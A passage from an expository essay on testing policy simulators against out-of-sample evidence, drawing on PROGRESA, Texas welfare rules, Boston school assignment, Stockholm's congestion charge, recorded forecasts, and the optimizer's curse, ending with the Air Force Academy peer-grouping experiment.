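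The model's largest errors were for children who were behind for their age but had finished primary school. It overpredicted their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. A government might particularly want to reach these children, because many of them leave school at that stage.

Even with these failures, this is much better evidence than a good fit to families without payments, because it concerns a new policy instrument, real money and a decision that matters to the family. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to evaluate policies that Mexico had not tried. One would stop the payments for grades 3 to 5, when nearly all children attend anyway, and raise the later payments by 43%. The model predicted that this would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter at the same cost.

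The trial provides less support for that forecast than for the original one. In the model, payments for younger children help parents afford to keep older ones in school, and dropping the early payments without raising the later ones would lose about 30% of the programme's effect on girls' schooling. Todd and Wolpin's survey also describes a much simpler model, by Leite, Narayan and Skoufias, which treats decisions about brothers and sisters as independent. That model also forecast PROGRESA's effects reliably. Both models can match the trial's results and still give different forecasts for the redesign, because every eligible family in the trial faced the same payment schedule. The trial did not show what happens when only the younger children's payments change.

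### Welfare rules in Texas

Randomised trials of large policies are rare, so Keane and Wolpin propose using the ordinary differences in policy between places. In the working paper for their article (Keane and Wolpin, 2006), they studied American women's decisions about school, work, marriage, pregnancy and welfare. They built their models with data from California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, and withheld Texas because it paid the lowest benefits. From 1967 to 1990, a woman in Texas with one child and no earnings could get an average of $377 a month. The averages in the other five states ranged from $480 in North Carolina to $654 in Michigan.

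They compared five models. One was a structural model, in which women consider the future when they make decisions. The other four were versions of a logit, a standard formula that calculates the probability of each choice from a person's circumstances. All five fitted the data from the five states about equally well.

One of the logits, which described each state's usual generosity by the averages of five features of its benefit rules, did badly on Texas. Its typical error in predicting the share of women on welfare was over 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it predicted very high welfare use in what was the least generous state. A significance test on the original five states had favoured including the averages. With only five states, five averages are enough to give each state its own level, whatever the real cause, much as simulator B's extra term lets it match every rate the town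 has tried. Keane and Wolpin conclude that testing on the withheld state revealed overfitting that the significance test had missed.

It was harder to decide which model was best. The logits with a separate adjustment for each state had the lowest errors in Texas. But Keane and Wolpin had to estimate the Texas adjustment from Texas data, because the other five states can't provide one, so these logits were partly fitted to the data they were tested on. When Keane and Wolpin used one of them to predict what would happen if the five states adopted Texas's low benefits, it predicted that many more women would go on welfare and many fewer would work.

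The structural model did somewhat worse in Texas, but its forecast for the same change was more believable. For Hispanic women in their early twenties, it predicted that welfare use would fall from 15.3% to 10.2% and employment would rise by 3 points. Keane and Wolpin find this model's forecasts the most reasonable, based on economic judgement rather than its score in Texas. It is sensible to use such judgement when a model predicts that lower benefits attract more people, but it would not help the council choose between simulators A and B at 60%.

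Texas also differs from the other states in ways other than its benefits. At its peak, welfare use among black women was about 30% in the five states and about 10% in Texas. But in the structural model, adopting Texas's rules lowers welfare use by only about 5 percentage points, even in the group that responds most. If that is right, most of the gap has other causes, and a model could predict Texas well even if it captured little about how women respond to benefits. In Mexico, random assignment meant that any such differences between the two groups of villages arose by chance.

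### Other withheld groups

The withheld group can also be the one without the policy. In a trial in rural India, described in Todd and Wolpin's survey, a charity paid teachers in 60 schools a 5% bonus for each day they attended beyond 20 in a month and deducted 5% for each day short of 20. A camera recorded their attendance. Teachers in another 60 schools received flat pay.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) built a model from data on the teachers with incentives and used it to predict accurately the attendance of those on flat pay. Since the model included the pay rules but not the cameras, they concluded that the cameras had added little. They then used the model to find a set of incentives that would produce the same absence rate at 22% lower cost. The successful test involved removing the incentives altogether, so it is only indirect evidence about the new scheme.

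Other tests in the survey had mixed results or failed. Lise, Seitz and Smith modelled a Canadian programme that topped up the wages of long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work. They used only data on people outside the programme to predict the rate of moving from welfare into work. Their prediction was very accurate for British Columbia but too high for New Brunswick.

Angelucci and Attanasio studied how PROGRESA's payments affected food spending in Mexican towns. Richer families usually spend a smaller share of their money on food, so a model built from families without the payments predicted that the share would fall, but it rose. The prediction relied on treating the new payments like other income, and families did not treat them that way. Angelucci and Attanasio suspect that this happened because the programme gave the money to women, while the model treated each household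 as a single decision-maker.

This was the same programme that Todd and Wolpin had used, though in towns and without random assignment. Treating the payments as wages may have worked well enough for school attendance, even if the payments were not equivalent to ordinary income in other decisions. A council should therefore test a simulator on the outcome it wants to forecast, because one that correctly predicts how many people leave the town may still be wrong about how many start taking payment in cash.

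### The case against withholding data

Withholding the 30% year deprives the simulator of the town's best evidence about high taxes. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, point out that an ideal Bayesian analyst would never withhold data. Such an analyst gives each model a starting probability, updates the probabilities with all the data, and averages the models' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities.

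Call that average ŷ\*. For any other forecast ŷ, the analyst's expected squared error is

expected squared error of ŷ\* + (ŷ − ŷ\*)²

The second term can't be negative, so a forecast that ignores some of the data can at best equal ŷ\*. Bayesian updating also penalises unnecessary complexity, so the ideal analyst doesn't need a holdout to prevent overfitting.

Schorfheide and Wolpin nevertheless defend holdouts, because modellers have incentives that this calculation leaves out. In their example, a policy-maker has run a trial of one school subsidy and wants to predict the effect of a subsidy twice as large. She hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. Each model starts with a restriction that makes extrapolation possible, such as treating a subsidy as equivalent to a lower child wage. A modeller who can see all the data can improve the fit by dropping the restriction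 and tuning the model to the trial's result. The policy-maker then learns little beyond the effect she has already measured.

If the policy-maker withholds the data on families who received the subsidy, the modellers have to predict its effect. Schorfheide and Wolpin reward each modeller by the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual result, so he maximises his expected score by reporting what he believes. Suppose a modeller believes there is a 70% chance that attendance will rise. If he reports 70%, his expected score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61. If he reports 90%, it falls to about −0.76. After scoring the predictions, the policy-maker releases the withheld data and the modellers re-estimate their models with all the data. The council could do the same by restoring the 30% year to the data before it makes a forecast for 60%.

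In a numerical example with 1,000 people, withholding data led to better forecasts than releasing everything. The best results came from withholding half the sample, so that the modellers saw only people with the subsidy or only people without it. Even then, the test picked the ideal analyst's choice of model only about 65% of the time on average, though it almost always did so when the subsidy had a very large effect. The example is deliberately simple and its numbers depend on the settings, but it is a reason not to choose a simulator based on one withheld regime.

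The defence also requires that the modellers haven't seen the withheld results. In the real trials that Schorfheide and Wolpin discuss, researchers had all the data and chose to set some aside. Petra Todd, for instance, had already co-written a study of PROGRESA's effect on school enrolment. Outsiders can't check whether she tuned the later model to those results, though the earlier study is no evidence that she did. Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no policy-maker who had used a holdout to choose between models.

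With language-model agents, leakage is a further risk, as it is in backtests, because the model may have learned PROGRESA's results from published papers.

### Using a holdout more than once

A withheld regime becomes less useful as a test each time a modeller learns from it. Suppose a simulator with no predictive skill has a 10% chance of passing. If a modeller tries 20 such simulators and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Versions of the same simulator usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but the best score would still overstate how well that simulator predicts.

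A modeller can use withheld data without intending to cheat. She sees that the prediction for 30% was too low, decides that moving must be more expensive than she had assumed, and tries again. Her new assumption may be an improvement, but she has now used the 30% year to build the simulator. The same thing happens when several teams publish their results on one dataset and learn from each other.

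Duflo and colleagues used the teachers on flat pay both to choose between versions of their model and to validate it. Keane and Wolpin gave detailed results for the logit that best fitted the original states and Texas together. Both are reasonable ways to choose a model, but they leave no unused data for testing the chosen model. A modeller with enough regimes can withhold two, using one to choose the model and the other for a single final test. If the town did this, it would have only one tax rate left to build the simulator from.

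### From 30% to 60%

The town's own test would go very well, since a straight line through the bases at 20% and 25% predicts the 30% base exactly. A properly run test would exclude Simulator B because its author used the 30% record.

A rival simulator built in good faith could still pass a strict test. Suppose another modeller expects residents to tolerate taxes up to 40% and then leave quickly. Her simulator follows the same straight line up to 40%, after which each further percentage point reduces the base by three. She needs only the records at 20% and 25% to fit the line, and her prediction for 30% is also exactly right. But at 60%, her simulator predicts a base of 20 and revenue of 12, both a third of simulator A's figures. A strict test excludes simulators built to match the answer, but it can't distinguish between simulators that disagree only at higher rates.

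Reporting how far the new regime lies from the nearest data makes this limit easier to see. One rough measure is that distance divided by the width of the range the data cover.

| Forecast | Range of the data used | Gap beyond the range | Gap divided by width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, from five states | $480 to $654 | $103 | 0.6 |
| Town at 30%, from earlier rates | 20% to 25% | 5 points | 1 |
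| Town at 60%, from all its rates | 20% to 30% | 30 points | 3 |

The Texas row uses average benefits for a woman with one child and no earnings, so it ignores changes over time and other features of the rules. The ratio also can't show where behaviour changes. If residents start to leave in large numbers at 32%, extrapolating even slightly beyond the data is dangerous.

The council would learn more from other towns. If it had records from thirty towns with rates between 10% and 45%, it could build the simulator from those below 30% and use it to predict outcomes in the rest. If the errors grew quickly between 30% and 45%, the council would have reason to distrust any forecast for 60%. If they stayed small, it would have better grounds for a forecast at 50%, provided its residents resemble those of the high-tax towns. For 60%, it would still have to assume that nothing new, such as the shops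 closing, happens above 45%.

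## Forecasts recorded before a new policy begins

A recorded forecast is a prediction that the forecaster fixes and dates before a new policy takes effect. Because the outcome does not exist yet, a language model cannot have read it and a modeller cannot adjust the simulator to match it. By contrast, backtests and holdout regimes use outcomes that already exist, so someone has to keep those outcomes away from the modeller and out of the training data.

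A forecast recorded before a policy begins can also test a simulator further outside past experience than old records can. If the council votes to raise its tax from 30% to 40% next January, a forecast recorded this year will test a simulator ten points above any rate the town has tried. At 40%, simulator A predicts revenue of 32 and simulator B predicts 30.80, so a year of accurate accounts could show which is closer.

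The drawback of recording forecasts before a policy begins is the wait for results. Le and colleagues' 68 forecasts about AI bills, for example, are still pending. The council would wait at least a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the simulator.

### What to fix in advance

A stranger should be able to score the forecast without asking the forecaster anything. For the rise to 40%, the council would fix the simulator and the outcome in advance, as in a backtest. It would also record the inputs, such as the expected number of households and the tax rates in neighbouring towns, and a scoring rule, such as the squared error and whether the result fell inside the simulator's 95% range. Finally, it would record a simple forecast for comparison, in this case a continuation of the past trend, which gives revenue of 32.

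Simulator A's forecast simply continues the trend, so it can't be more accurate than the trend forecast it is compared with. If revenue came to 31, that would be some evidence in favor of simulator B.

A complete record does not prevent selective reporting. Someone who records twenty forecasts can later publicise only the best one, so the council should keep a public list of all of them. If the council worries that residents will react to the forecast itself, it can leave a sealed copy with its auditor.

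### School choice in Boston

Families in Boston rank public schools from a list that depends on where they live, and an algorithm then assigns the places. In 2012 the city wanted to change the lists so that children would attend schools closer to home. Its leaders asked researchers Parag Pathak and Peng Shi to forecast the effects of several plans, and drew on their report when choosing one.

In January 2014, before families first ranked schools under the reform, Pathak and Shi published updated forecasts and a plan for checking them in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014). They reported the results in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018). For the younger of the two grades they studied, an optional year before compulsory schooling, the reform removed 16 schools from the average applicant's list of available schools, kept 9 and added 2 or 3.

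Their main model, a multinomial logit, gives each school a score for each child:

u = δ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here δ is the school's general appeal, the x's are facts such as walking distance or whether a sibling attends, the β's are the weights families put on those facts, and ε is random personal taste. Pathak and Shi estimated δ and the β's from past rankings. Then, in each of 1,000 runs, they simulated the applicants, had each one rank the schools on the new list by score, and ran the city's assignment algorithm. Past rankings are a reasonable guide to preferences because the algorithm gives families no reason to misstate what they prefer.

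The rival forecast came from a rule that needs no estimation. It assumes that families rank the child's current school first, then a sibling's school. If the child is still learning English, programmes designed for English learners come next. Families rank the remaining schools by official rating and, among equally rated schools, prefer the nearest.

Pathak and Shi also planned a more flexible logit in which the weights vary between families. They fixed its design in advance but couldn't finish the calculations before the reform, so its forecasts were not, strictly speaking, recorded beforehand. The flexible logit performed almost identically to the simpler one.

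Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes in each of 14 neighbourhoods: a child's chance of getting into a highly rated school if the family wanted one, the average distance to the assigned school, and the number of children left without a place after the first round. After a backtest on the previous year, they predicted that the logit would beat the simple rule in both grades. The table combines the errors for all the neighbourhoods, so lower figures are better. The last two columns show the errors when the forecast applicants were replaced with the children who actually applied.

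| Grade and outcome | Logit, as recorded | Simple rule, as recorded | Logit, real applicants | Simple rule, real applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger: access to rated schools (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| Younger: distance (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Younger: children without a place | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Older: access to rated schools (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
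| Older: distance (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Older: children without a place | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

The logit model's forecasts, as recorded, easily won the comparison for the younger grade but lost on two of the three outcomes for the older one. Its 95% ranges were also much too narrow. For the number of older children without a place, they contained the true figure in only 2 of the 14 neighbourhoods.

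With the real applicants, the logit was better on every row. Its error for children without a place fell by about two-thirds in both grades, so most of that error had come from misjudging who would apply. Its error for older children's access to rated schools fell only from 15 to 12. The simple rule's error on that outcome rose from 13 to 22. In the recorded forecast, the rule's mistakes about families' choices had happened to offset the mistakes about applicants, so its score overstated how well it predicted those choices.

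Pathak and Shi's forecast of applicants was badly wrong in places. In the older grade, they expected 1,482 children already in the city's schools to apply, with a standard deviation of 30, but 2,051 did. They had misunderstood how the city coded the places of continuing pupils, an error they think they might have foreseen. They also expected 31% of applicants to that grade to be learning English, but 15% were. They could hardly have foreseen this error, because a different office had changed the language test and even the enrolment staff they worked with didn't expect the effect.

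The choice model itself held up well. Pathak and Shi re-estimated it from the rankings families submitted after the reform, and its predictions hardly improved. This is unusually direct evidence of invariance, since families kept choosing in much the same way under the new rules. But the new rules had mostly shortened a familiar list of schools. About 90% of the top five choices under the new plan were schools the same child could have ranked under the old one. Invariance would be a much stronger assumption for a 60% tax.

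To their knowledge, nobody since the 1970s had published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then checked them. In that decade, the economist Daniel McFadden and his team studied BART, a new railway around San Francisco. They surveyed commuters in 1972, before the trains ran, and predicted how the same people would travel in 1975. The forecasts were quite accurate, and far more so than an official forecast that BART would carry 15% of commuting trips. McFadden later said his team was "lucky to be so accurate", given how wide the margins of error had been.

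### Congestion charges in Sweden

In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers the equivalent of one or two euros, depending on the time of day, to cross into or out of its inner city. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that traffic across the boundary settled at about 22% below its 2005 level during charging hours. The city had set the charge to cut traffic by 10% to 15%. That range was a political target, so the gap between it and 22% doesn't measure any forecast's error.

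Before the congestion charge began, planners forecast its effects with a transport model. Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, compared those forecasts with what happened. They conclude that the model predicted traffic at the bottlenecks, public transport use, driving in the centre and traffic on the ring roads well enough for planners to design the scheme correctly. The model's forecasts were also considerably better than experts' unaided judgement.

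The model did not predict the substantial fall in queuing times. It was static, meaning that it calculated average conditions on each road and couldn't represent a queue that grows until it blocks the junction behind it. *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) finds that the model also overestimated the charge's effect on traffic volumes. The errors may have differed by time of day, since *Forecasting effects of congestion charges* (West, Börjesson and Engelson, 2016) reports that the model underestimated the fall in traffic outside peak hours.

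Whether the model did "well enough" therefore depends on what it is used for. It could help planners design the scheme, but West and colleagues say it couldn't be used to calculate the scheme's social benefit, much of which came from shorter queues. Fixing a scoring rule in advance would have required specifying the use, and would have left less room to judge the model generously once the charge had succeeded.

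Gothenburg introduced its own charge in 2013. West and colleagues found that the same national model system predicted an 11% fall in peak traffic across the boundary, and the observed fall was 12%. On selected roads, it predicted that journey times would fall by 14.0%, and they fell by 14.6%. These matches are close, but they come from an updated version of the model, not the original forecast. West and colleagues also had to adjust their survey-based estimates of how much drivers would pay to save time so that they were consistent with observed outcomes.

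Even the updated model underestimated how many crossings would be free. Drivers who crossed the boundary more than once within an hour paid only once, and the model implied that this rule would make about 30% of crossings free. The actual figure was 45%, mainly because the model left out people who drove in and back out within the hour.

### When events depart from the scenario

Most policy forecasts apply only if the policy takes a certain form and other conditions turn out as assumed. West and colleagues give this as one reason why checks on transport forecasts are rare. Planners often make the forecast long before the project starts, so the forecast's inputs are out of date by then, and in many cases the project has changed.

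Suppose the council records simulator A's forecast of 32 for a 40% tax, then loses its nerve and sets the rate at 35%. Revenue comes to 29. The forecast looks too high by 3, but its scenario never happened. If the council runs the same frozen simulator at 35%, it gets 29.75, and the gap divides into two parts:

29 − 32 = (29 − 29.75) + (29.75 − 32)

The first bracket, −0.75, is the simulator's error at the rate that took effect. The second, −2.25, comes from the change in scenario. The forecast for 40% is still untested.

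Starting in December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several research teams to project the epidemic months ahead under shared scenarios, such as faster or slower vaccination. Howerton and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (2023) that the scenarios stayed close to events for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant made their assumptions obsolete. During those weeks, a combination of the teams' models was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its uncertainty ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

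Judging the models on those periods is fair to the modellers, who never claimed to predict new variants. But officials had to decide without knowing how long a scenario would last, so the projections were less reliable for them than the scores suggest. The scores also can't show whether the models got the effect of faster vaccination right, because at most one of two rival vaccination scenarios could come true.

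When no scenario comes close, evaluators can update the forecast by rerunning the frozen simulator with the real inputs, as Pathak and Shi did with Boston's applicants. They should replace only inputs that the policy couldn't have affected. For example, they can add a national recession, which the town's tax can't have caused, but not the true number of households in the town. The tax may have driven some households away, so supplying that number would give the simulator part of the answer.

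Boston's reform may have affected how many children applied. Fewer new children applied than Pathak and Shi had forecast. The city may have had fewer children of that age, or more families may have chosen charter schools, private schools or neighbouring districts. If the reform put some families off, the number of applicants was partly an effect of the policy, and the adjusted scores overstate the model's accuracy. Pathak and Shi couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right. The unadjusted scores remain the better measure of the forecast that the city could have used.

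Pathak and Shi advise forecasters to try a range of values for such inputs and report whether the conclusions change. If the council recorded all those versions of its forecast in advance, it would be more likely to find later that one was close to what happened. It should also decide beforehand how much error to accept, or it may be tempted to choose a limit afterwards that makes its forecasts count as successes.

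### Which forecasts get tested

Governments usually adopt policies that they expect to work, and forecasts help form that expectation, so the forecasts that anyone can check are not a fair sample. If 100 towns consult the same simulator about a tax rise, and each adopts the rise only if the simulator predicts more revenue, then researchers can compare only the predictions of more revenue with what happened after the rise.

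| | Revenue would rise | Revenue would fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator predicts a rise, town adopts it | 40 | 10 |
| Simulator predicts a fall, town rejects it | 20 | 30 |

The simulator was right for 80% of the 50 towns that went ahead, but for only 70% of all 100 towns. Twenty of the towns that didn't go ahead gave up revenue because of a wrong forecast, and they will never find out. With different numbers, the tested forecasts could be less accurate than the rest, and the outcomes alone wouldn't show which way the bias ran.

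People who want a project may also influence its forecast. West and colleagues cite research by Bent Flyvbjerg, who found that forecasts for large rail projects greatly overestimated demand, mainly because people had manipulated the assumptions. Several studies found overestimates for toll roads too, though some recent ones found fairly accurate forecasts. If promoters inflate forecasts to win approval, the errors found after projects are completed can't be blamed on the models alone.

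Stockholm's charge is less affected by this kind of selection, because the city didn't adopt it because of a favourable forecast. Eliasson recounts that the Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce tolls. After the 2002 election, the Green party demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a national government, and the Social Democrats agreed. Policies that result from a bargain like this, or from a court ruling, make better tests than policies chosen because a model recommended them.

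Eliasson and colleagues conclude from Stockholm that charges will most likely reduce congestion in another city if a model predicts they will. Even if that is right, it covers only favourable forecasts. A city whose model predicts no benefit will probably not introduce a charge, so a model that is too pessimistic can go uncorrected for decades.

Pathak and Shi examined whether better forecasts would have changed the ranking of eight options for Boston, including the old system. Seven had no outcome in 2014, so the reference ranking came from their own logit model, using applicants and choices from after the reform. The logit with pre-reform data ordered 16% of the pairs of plans differently from the reference, compared with 32% for the simple rule. This comparison favours the logit because the reference came from an updated version of the same model.

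In the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood, the plan that Boston adopted ranked third of the eight plans on younger children's access to rated schools when the logit used the earlier data, but seventh in the updated reference. Pathak and Shi say that Boston might have chosen differently with a better forecast of applicants, but the new ranking can't be confirmed because the rejected plans have no results.

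The council can reduce the problem a little by recording forecasts for the options it rejects. If a similar town later adopts one of them, the council can run the frozen simulator with that town's data and score the result. It would learn more by running a trial to test the simulator, especially a trial of a policy that the simulator predicts will fail. Without such evidence, a council that believes simulator B's forecast for a 60% tax will never find out whether the forecast was wrong.

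## Why an optimizer seeks out policies that cannot be checked

When towns adopt a tax only if a simulator predicts good results, the simulator's errors affect which policies go ahead. The effect is much larger with an optimizer, because it may compare thousands of policies and keep only one.

The argument that this leads to policies nobody can check has four premises.

1. The predicted value of a policy equals its true value plus an error.
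2. The available checks limit that error only for policies close to ones already tried.
3. The errors spread more widely, in both directions, as policies get further from those already tried.
4. The optimizer picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so a policy can win because it is good or because its error is large and positive.

If all four hold, the winner will tend to lie outside the support, and the simulator will tend to overestimate it.

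The first premise is true by definition. The second follows from the limits of backtests, natural experiments, holdout regimes and recorded forecasts. Simulators A and B illustrate the third, since they nearly agree up to 30% but predict very different tax bases at 60%. The fourth premise describes how an optimizer works, and its consequence has a short proof.

### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even if the estimate for each option, taken alone, is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

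Write V for a policy's predicted value and μ for its true value. Let c be the policy that the optimizer chooses and b the policy that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first inequality holds because b is truly best, so μ(b) is at least μ(c). The second holds because the optimizer chose c, so V(c) is at least V(b). The last expression is the error for policy b. If the predictions are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the first expression, the error for the chosen policy, must average zero or more.

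Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives this proof and reproduces Smith and Winkler's calculations of the curse's size. These calculations are for the case where all the options have the same true value and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
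| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand options, so the overestimate keeps growing as the search widens, but more and more slowly.

Real policies differ in value, which weakens the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave that overestimate as 0.22. With gaps of three standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.07. The curse is therefore serious when errors are large compared with the real differences between policies. Under the third premise, such errors are more likely far from the data.

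Shared errors also make the optimizer less likely to choose a policy because its forecast is too high. If a simulator overstates the town's population by 5%, it may inflate the predicted revenue for every tax rate by the same proportion, which leaves the ranking of the rates unchanged. Forecasts for neighbouring rates also share most of their errors, so testing a thousand rates between 30% and 60% gives the optimizer far fewer than a thousand independent chances to find one whose revenue is overestimated by chance.

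*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This is right if all the estimates are equally reliable, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet. But if some estimates are much less reliable than others, a more uncertain option can get a higher estimate than a better one and be chosen instead, as the blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*.

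### Ten near policies and ten distant ones

Suppose the council is comparing twenty policies that would all raise the same revenue. Ten are close to what it has already tried, and the simulator's errors for them have a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are far from anything the council has tried, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5. On average, the simulator overestimates the best-looking near policy by about 1.54 and the best-looking distant one by about 7.7.

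An optimizer comparing all twenty policies will choose a distant one about 99% of the time. In this example the choice costs the town no revenue, but the council will probably plan to spend money the town won't receive.

Now suppose that each distant policy would actually raise 3 less than each near one. Relative to the true value of the near policies, the highest prediction for a distant policy averages 7.7 − 3 = 4.7, and the highest for a near policy averages 1.5. Because the council asked for the policy with the highest prediction, the optimizer still chooses a distant one about 86% of the time, and each time the town raises 3 less than it would have with a near policy.

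### The search for the best tax rate

An optimizer searching simulator A would choose exactly 60%, which is outside the range of rates the town has tried. It would go outside that range even if A were perfectly accurate. Revenue was still rising at 30%, the highest rate tried, so any simulator that continues the trend even briefly will predict more revenue at some higher rate. Simulator B is far more pessimistic, but its predicted revenue peaks at about 41%, which is also outside the range.

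Errors in the data can push the optimizer's search further from the recorded tax rates. Suppose A is true and the modeller draws a straight line through the last two recorded tax bases. If the clerk recorded the base at 25% as 94 instead of 95, the base would appear to fall by 0.8 for each percentage point of tax, and if the clerk recorded it as 96, by 1.2. The table shows what an optimizer would choose in each case.

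| Estimated fall in base per point of tax | Chosen rate | Predicted revenue | True revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 71.25% | 40.61 | 34.73 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| 1.2 | 52.5% | 33.08 | 35.44 |

The two mistakes are the same size, but they don't cancel out when the optimizer chooses the tax rate. If the simulator understates residents' response to tax, the optimizer picks a higher rate, farther from the data, where the same mistake causes a larger prediction error, and the prediction is 5.88 too high. If the simulator overstates the response, the optimizer stays closer to the data, and the prediction is only 2.36 too low. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the prediction is about 1.8 too high on average, whereas at any fixed rate the errors would cancel exactly.

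Policies with several settings make it even harder to stay near the data. Suppose the town had a separate tax rate for each of seven income brackets and had changed all seven rates twice, so that it had tried three values of each. Those values can be combined in 3⁷, or 2,187, ways, but the town would have tried only three of them. An optimizer restricted to those values would still almost certainly choose a combination the town had never tried.

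### Errors that more runs do not remove

Suppose a language-model simulator's predicted revenue at 60% varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. The average of 100 runs has a standard deviation of 5/√100, or 0.5. This part of the error is random, and the council can make it as small as it likes by averaging more runs.

Structural error comes from how the simulator represents people and institutions, and it is the same in every run. If the program gives residents no way to take payment in cash, it might overstate revenue at a 60% tax rate by 8 every time. After 100 runs, the council would have a precise average that is still about 8 too high. Simulator A has no random error, so it would predict 36 in every run, whether or not residents would tolerate the tax.

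An optimizer can exploit both random and structural errors in a simulator, but only the random errors are easy to remove afterwards. Rerunning the simulator with the chosen policy produces new random errors that did not affect the choice, so the average of the new runs is free of the bias that selection introduced through random error. The structural error remains because the simulator still has the same omission.

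The proof of the optimizer's curse assumes that errors average zero for each policy. That may be reasonable before the council commissions a simulator, when the structural error could go either way. Once the simulator is finished, its structural error is fixed and may be mostly in one direction. A simulator that omits ways to avoid tax will overstate revenue at every high rate, and probably by more as the rate rises. This bias moves the optimizer towards high rates even without chance errors.

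A more thorough search can make this worse. A crude optimizer might stop at 45% because it tried only a few rates, while a better one would find the rate at which the simulator most overestimates revenue by leaving out the cash economy. That rate would have a higher predicted value, but the town might collect less than it would at 45%.

### Where the argument weakens

The argument depends on how a simulator errs far from the data, and some simulators underestimate policies there. In the example with twenty equally good policies, suppose the simulator underestimates the distant ones by 10 on average. The predicted value of the best-looking distant policy is then 2.3 below its true value on average, and the optimizer chooses a near policy about 90% of the time. But with this simulator the optimizer would also reject distant policies that were actually better, and the council would never see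 the revenue it had missed.

Some statistical methods, such as those that average similar past cases, instead give nearly the same prediction for every policy beyond the edge of the data. Whether this keeps the optimizer near the data depends on what the method predicts. If it predicts revenue, and revenue stays at 27 above a tax rate of 30%, the optimizer gains nothing by going higher. If it predicts the tax base, and the base stays at 90, the calculated revenue keeps rising with the rate, from 54 at 60% to 90 at 100%, so the optimizer would recommend a rate of 100%.

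The best policy may also fall within the range already tried. If comparable towns had tried rates up to 70% and collected the most at 50%, an optimizer using their records would probably choose a rate near 50%. It might still overestimate the revenue a little, but the council could check the forecast against what those towns collected.

The third premise is only a tendency. Errors don't grow without limit, since a tax base can't be negative and nobody expects a 100% tax to raise much. A new policy, such as a country's first wage tax, may also be closer to the data than it looks.

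Even if all four premises hold, the optimizer may have chosen well, because 60% is the best rate if simulator A is right. But the optimizer would also recommend 60% if A were wrong, so the council can't tell from the recommendation whether A is right.

### Peer groups at the Air Force Academy

*From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) tested an optimized policy of this kind in a real experiment. The researchers tried to improve the grades of the weakest first-year students at the US Air Force Academy by choosing their classmates. They predicted the effects with a regression model, which served as a very simple social simulator.

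The academy divides its first-year students into squadrons of about 30 who live, eat and study together. For years it had assigned them at random, apart from spreading groups such as women and athletes evenly. Some students therefore had stronger classmates than others by chance, which gave Carrell and colleagues a natural experiment. They used school records and test scores to predict each student's grades, then sorted students into thirds by those predictions. Students in the bottom third got better grades when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Their grade point average was about 0.046 higher when that share was ten percentage points higher. The average at the academy was 2.79.

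Carrell and colleagues then used an optimizer to assign half of the students who entered in 2007 and 2008 to squadrons. It searched for the assignment that made the lowest share of high verbal scorers in any weak student's squadron as high as possible. The squadrons had to be equal in size and contain similar numbers of women, athletes and ethnic minorities. The academy assigned the other half, the control group, in the usual way.

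The optimizer created two unusual kinds of squadron. One had many weak students and many high verbal scorers, but few students in between. The other had mostly middling students. The table shows the predicted and actual effects on grade point average, compared with the control group.

| Students, by expected grades | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
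| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The policy appears to have harmed the students it was meant to help, though the effects are small and the harm is only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.055). The evidence that the prediction was wrong is stronger. Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times assuming their model was right, and the effect on the weakest students was negative in only 39 runs.

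A chance correlation doesn't explain the failure well. Carrell and colleagues had looked at several characteristics of classmates and used the one with the clearest effect, which can produce an optimizer's curse. But the effect appeared in both halves of the earlier data. During the experiment, strong classmates still seemed to help weak students in the control group's randomly mixed squadrons, and the effect was if anything larger than before.

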